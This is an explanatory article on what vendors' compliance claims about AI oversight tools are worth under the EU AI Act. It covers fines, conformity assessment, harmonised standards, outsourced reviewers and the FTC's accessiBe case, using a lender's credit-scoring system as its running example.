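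## What compliance claims for oversight tools are worth

The lender could hire another officer to test its decisions and improve its records, or it could buy a product from one of the many companies that sell oversight tools. Some of these tools supply part of what the law requires, but none supplies all of it.

| Product | What it can supply | What the lender must add |
|---|---|---|
| Approval queue | A screen that holds an application until an officer acts | Officers who read the file and can change the outcome |
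| Escalation software | A trigger, and routing to a suitable reviewer | A check on the cases that the trigger leaves out |
| Logging product | A record of who acted and when | Reviewers' reasons, and someone who examines the log |
| Outsourced reviewers | People and working hours | Authority, access to documents and enough time per file |
| Audit or certificate | An outside opinion on procedures | Evidence that the procedures work on real applications |

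### Fines and deadlines

Sales material often opens with the penalty. *EU AI Act Article 14*, a guide by von Hildebrand that promotes an audit by the compliance company Vigilia, warns of "fines up to €35 million or 6% of global turnover" from 2 August 2026. Under Article 99, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII Penalties*, the €35 million maximum applies only to prohibited AI practices, and the matching percentage is 7%, not 6%. Providers and deployers who breach their duties for high-risk AI systems face a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

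The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized companies and, under the 2026 amendments, to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. If the lender is a small company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million, about one twenty-ninth of the guide's figure. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, half of what the guide's percentage implies. Authorities must also consider the circumstances, including how many people the breach affected and whether it was intentional or negligent.

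The August date was correct until the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, so the guide may be out of date. Its other errors are older. The 6 per cent figure and the reference to Article 29 for deployers' duties, which are now in Article 26, both match the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The advertised audit covers Articles 9, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 52, so a lender that bought it would get no check against Article 26, which contains most of its duties as a deployer.

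WalkMe, which sells on-screen guidance for business software, also gives the August date in *AI Human Oversight* (2026). It updated the article on 29 July 2026, two days after the postponement took effect. A customer who believed the article that day would have expected the duties to apply in four days instead of 16 months.

### Claims about what satisfies Article 14

ServisBOT sells AI for contact centres. In *Presence Isn't Oversight*, written for the company, O'Neill describes a system where the AI handles a conversation until a measure such as its confidence or the customer's frustration crosses a threshold, and a person then takes over. O'Neill claims this "cleanly satisfies" the override requirement in Article 14(4)(d).

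That fairly describes the conversations a person takes over, but Article 14(4)(d) covers "any particular situation", including those that never cross the threshold. At the lender, the claim would hold for 1,000 applications, but staff might still be unable to find and reverse a decision among the other 9,000. O'Neill does say that takeover alone isn't enough, because someone must also monitor the AI and be able to halt the whole system, but a buyer who remembers only the two quoted words would miss that.

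O'Neill also describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a right that people must invoke, usually after the decision. But the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a lender that waited for complaints could already be breaking the law.

Other claims overstate the law. Von Hildebrand lists hiring, credit and benefits decisions as cases that require a human in the loop. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, recommends something similar, but Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification. A lender that believes the claim might protect its applicants better, but it could also buy more review software than it needs.

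Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how the provider designs a system, and Article 26 governs what the deployer does. WalkMe wrongly tells readers that Article 14 requires deployers to ensure meaningful oversight. It cites its own "EU AI Act messaging source document" for much of its account of the law. A lender that relied on WalkMe's account might add review prompts to a scoring system without asking whether the provider had built a way to stop the system.

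### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out this procedure, called internal control, for every area in Annex III except biometrics, and it "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". If a consultant sells the lender's software company an "Article 14 certificate", that is a private opinion, which may be well informed but is not a step in the legal procedure.

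The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A provider can choose internal control, which means assessing its own compliance, only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither is available, the provider must use a notified body, which is an outside assessor. So the company that supplies a stadium's face-matching cameras may need an outside assessment, while the company that supplies the lender's scoring system does not.

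Self-assessment still carries more weight than a marketing claim, because the provider must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and authorities can fine the provider if the system does not comply. The provider must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to credit scoring and the other areas, taking into account how well internal control has worked.

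Neither procedure assesses the lender's four officers. Conformity assessment covers the system the provider supplies, so a deployer can use a compliant system and still have its reviewers spend two minutes on each file.

### Presumption of conformity

A provider gets stronger legal protection by following a harmonised standard. The European Commission explains that authorities must then presume the system meets the matching requirements unless they can disprove it. This presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Before that, the Commission checks that the standard's published text reflects the law.

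The first AI Act standard shows why the citation matters. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the policies and procedures that a provider uses to keep its products compliant. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 23 July, the British standards body BSI announced in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard was "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". But the standard did not provide that presumption until almost three months later, when the Commission decision citing it took effect on 14 October.

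The announcement was also too broad. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, in the AI standards newsletter adamleonsmith, identifies the relevant requirements as those of Article 17, on quality management. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the standard is for organisations that provide AI systems. A software company that follows EN 18286 can therefore benefit from the presumption for its quality management, but there is no presumption that a credit officer can use the override button in its software. A lender that only buys the system gets no presumption for its own oversight.

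No harmonised standard on human oversight has been cited yet. The oversight document, prEN 18229-3, is a draft, and EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard published when the European Parliament updated its briefing in October.

Neither part of EN 18229 currently gives a provider a presumption of conformity, but some sellers write as if it did. *Article 14 AI Act*, from ADVISORI, a German consultancy whose services include automated escalation systems, describes EN 18229-1 as the standard for human oversight and as "recognised evidence of conformity". The draft of part 1 published in May 2026 covers logging rather than oversight, though ADVISORI may have written its page when a single draft covered both.

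### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an auditor found the organisation's management system met the standard, with policies, assigned responsibilities and processes for handling risk. This is useful when choosing a supplier, because an audit might reveal, for example, that a software company has no one responsible for investigating customers' reports of bad refusals, which would make it a poor choice.

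An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a European standard, EN 18286. An annex maps the clauses of EN 18286 to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a certified company reuse some of its work.

The certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI, so it also does not show that a particular product meets Article 14. Its scope may cover only part of the business. A supplier could hold a valid certificate for the department that develops its chatbots and still sell the lender a scoring system from another department. Even if it covered the right department, the auditor would not normally have measured how many wrongful refusals the lender's officers catch.

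### Why a tool cannot discharge the duty alone

The deployer must provide the overseers, but Article 26(3), as published by the European Commission, lets it decide how to organise its own resources for this. The lender may therefore buy tools and services but remains responsible for whether the arrangement works.

Software can display an alert, hold a decision until someone acts, record the action and provide an override button. In the payslip example, it could show the officer that the extracted income of €340 does not match the bank deposits. It can't make the lender give the officer time to open the payslip, or protect an officer whose manager dislikes overrides.

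Default settings can also give a false sense of security. Von Hildebrand's example of a well-designed hiring tool shuts itself down if accuracy falls below 80 per cent. The lender's system is 95 per cent accurate, with 500 wrong decisions in 10,000. With the same setting, it would keep running even if its errors almost quadrupled to 1,900 a month. The lender would also need to measure accuracy, which software cannot do for refused applicants when nobody knows whether the refusal was correct.

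The same example gives hiring managers 30 minutes of training on automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours. Training may be worth buying, but a completion certificate is weak evidence of competence.

Outsourced reviewers can supply working hours more directly. Article 26 does not require overseers to be the deployer's employees, and the amended Article 4 expects organisations to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. But the price limits how much review the lender gets. At the earlier rate of €45 an hour, 40 minutes of an officer's time costs €30. A contractor who charges €3 per file and pays its reviewers the same rate can afford four minutes per file, before overheads or profit.

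Contractors also need the power to override the lender's software. If they can only recommend a change and the software still issues the refusal, their involvement is not meaningful. The lender could give them this power, but it would then have to accept decisions that cost it money. A contractor that depends on the lender for most of its income may be reluctant to make many of those decisions.

### The case for buying a tool

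Sellers have a good argument that the lender cannot oversee 120,000 decisions a year without software. If an auditor asks for ten files from five months ago, staff need a system that can find them and show what happened. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, which takes software of this kind.

WalkMe adds that reviewers often lack support at the moment of decision. An officer may see the AI's recommendation in one program and act on it in another, and neither may have been designed for oversight. WalkMe proposes adding a short explanation and an acknowledgement step where the officer makes the decision, with an override that takes at most three steps. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed more errors when rejecting the AI's figure took extra work, which supports making overrides easy.

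The evidence for acknowledgement prompts is weaker. In Anthropic's test, 86 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command. An officer who must click "I have reviewed this" 12 times a day may eventually click without reading. WalkMe's recommended log would record the user, time, tool and task, and whether the officer accepted or overrode the output. It would not necessarily show what the officer had read or why they agreed, which is the kind of evidence Uber could not produce.

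O'Neill's stronger point is that if a product is designed without a way to override or halt the AI, the organisation using it can't fix that by writing a policy. This is also why Article 14 places duties on providers. A lender with excellent officers but no working stop function still couldn't halt a faulty update quickly.

Good tools may also help a company if something goes wrong, because authorities setting a fine must take into account the technical and organisational measures the company had implemented. A lender that had bought software for sampling unescalated decisions, used it every month and acted on the results could cite this as evidence, whereas proof of purchase alone would count for much less.

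A tool's value depends on which errors it can help correct. If better screens raised the officers' detection rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the officers would correct 30 more of the 300 wrong proposals in the queue each month. The 200 errors outside the queue would remain unless the lender also bought a better trigger or paid someone to look for them.

### What sellers risk by overclaiming

Marketing can change a seller's legal position in the EU. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the uses its provider describes in promotional and sales materials. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not override those descriptions.

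A company that sells an AI agent for sorting documents may be the provider of a high-risk system if its website features a bank that uses the agent to refuse loans, even if the company's terms exclude credit decisions. It would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 and complete a conformity assessment, and it could be fined for not complying. A product that only stores logs or displays a queue carries less of this risk because it may not be an AI system.

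Suppliers of components have a separate duty. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose tools or services it uses in that system to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Since the amendment, breaching this duty carries the same maximum fine as breaching the high-risk duties. The rule exempts most free and open-source tools. If the lender built its own scoring model and integrated a purchased escalation tool, it would be the provider and would need such an agreement with the seller.

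In the UK, the ICO expects developers of recruitment tools to review how they design and market them, with meaningful human involvement in mind. Developers may need to give customers new advice. The ICO had found that many suppliers did not market their tools for making decisions, but its later work with employers suggested that some customers used them that way. A supplier that calls its product "decision support" should therefore check whether customers ever read the files of low-scoring candidates.

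In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make compliance claims they cannot support.

The closest precedent is the FTC's case against accessiBe, which sold a plug-in that it advertised as using AI to make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to make basic elements such as menus, headings and images compliant on some customers' sites, and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent. In 2025, the FTC finalised an order that required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products could make any website compliant.

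accessiBe's customers were mostly businesses that wanted to meet a duty by adding software to an existing product, and the lender might add a review layer to its scoring system for the same reason. A promise that the layer "makes you Article 14 compliant" would be even harder to support, because compliance also depends on the provider's design and the lender's staff.

But the case was settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. An expert can also test a web page against criteria in the accessibility guidelines, while regulators have yet to decide much of what Article 14 requires. That would make it harder for the FTC to prove that a claim about oversight was false, although the seller would still need some basis for it. A company that promises only to "help" with compliance takes a smaller risk, and its customers should expect less from it.

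### What a buyer should ask for

Vigilia's audit takes 20 minutes, half the time an officer spends on one of the lender's escalated files, and costs €499, about as much as 11 hours of the officer's work. The audit might reveal a missing document, but the lender would learn more about its oversight by having the officer spend those 11 hours reviewing 16 unescalated applications.

Before buying a larger product, the lender should ask the seller for:

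- **The legal provision.** The seller should name the paragraph that each function addresses, and state which duties remain with the lender.
- **The intended purpose in writing.** If the product is a high-risk AI system, this should include consumer credit scoring, and the instructions for use and the sales material should agree with it.
- **The basis of any certificate.** The lender needs to know who issued it, which standard, product and version it covers, and whether the Official Journal has cited that standard for human oversight.
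- **Results from comparable work.** These should include how many errors reviewers caught with and without the tool, and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturned.
- **Trigger recall on the lender's own past cases.** A figure from another lender may not apply to its freelancers or recent immigrants.
- **A way to examine unescalated decisions.** Staff should be able to draw random samples, compare groups of applicants and add test files that cannot reach a real applicant.
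- **A sample log.** It should show what the reviewer saw and why they agreed or disagreed, and the lender should be able to export it after the contract ends.
- **Working conditions for outsourced reviewers.** The contract should set their qualifications, minimum time per file and authority to override, and should not pay them more for agreeing with the system.
- **Notice of changes.** The seller should tell the lender before it alters the model, the confidence score or the trigger, so that the lender can test them again.

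The lender should also check any answer before repeating it to an authority. Under Article 99(5), a company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its turnover, and the lower amount again applies to small companies. If the lender submits a seller's untested detection rate as its own, the authority may hold the lender responsible for it.
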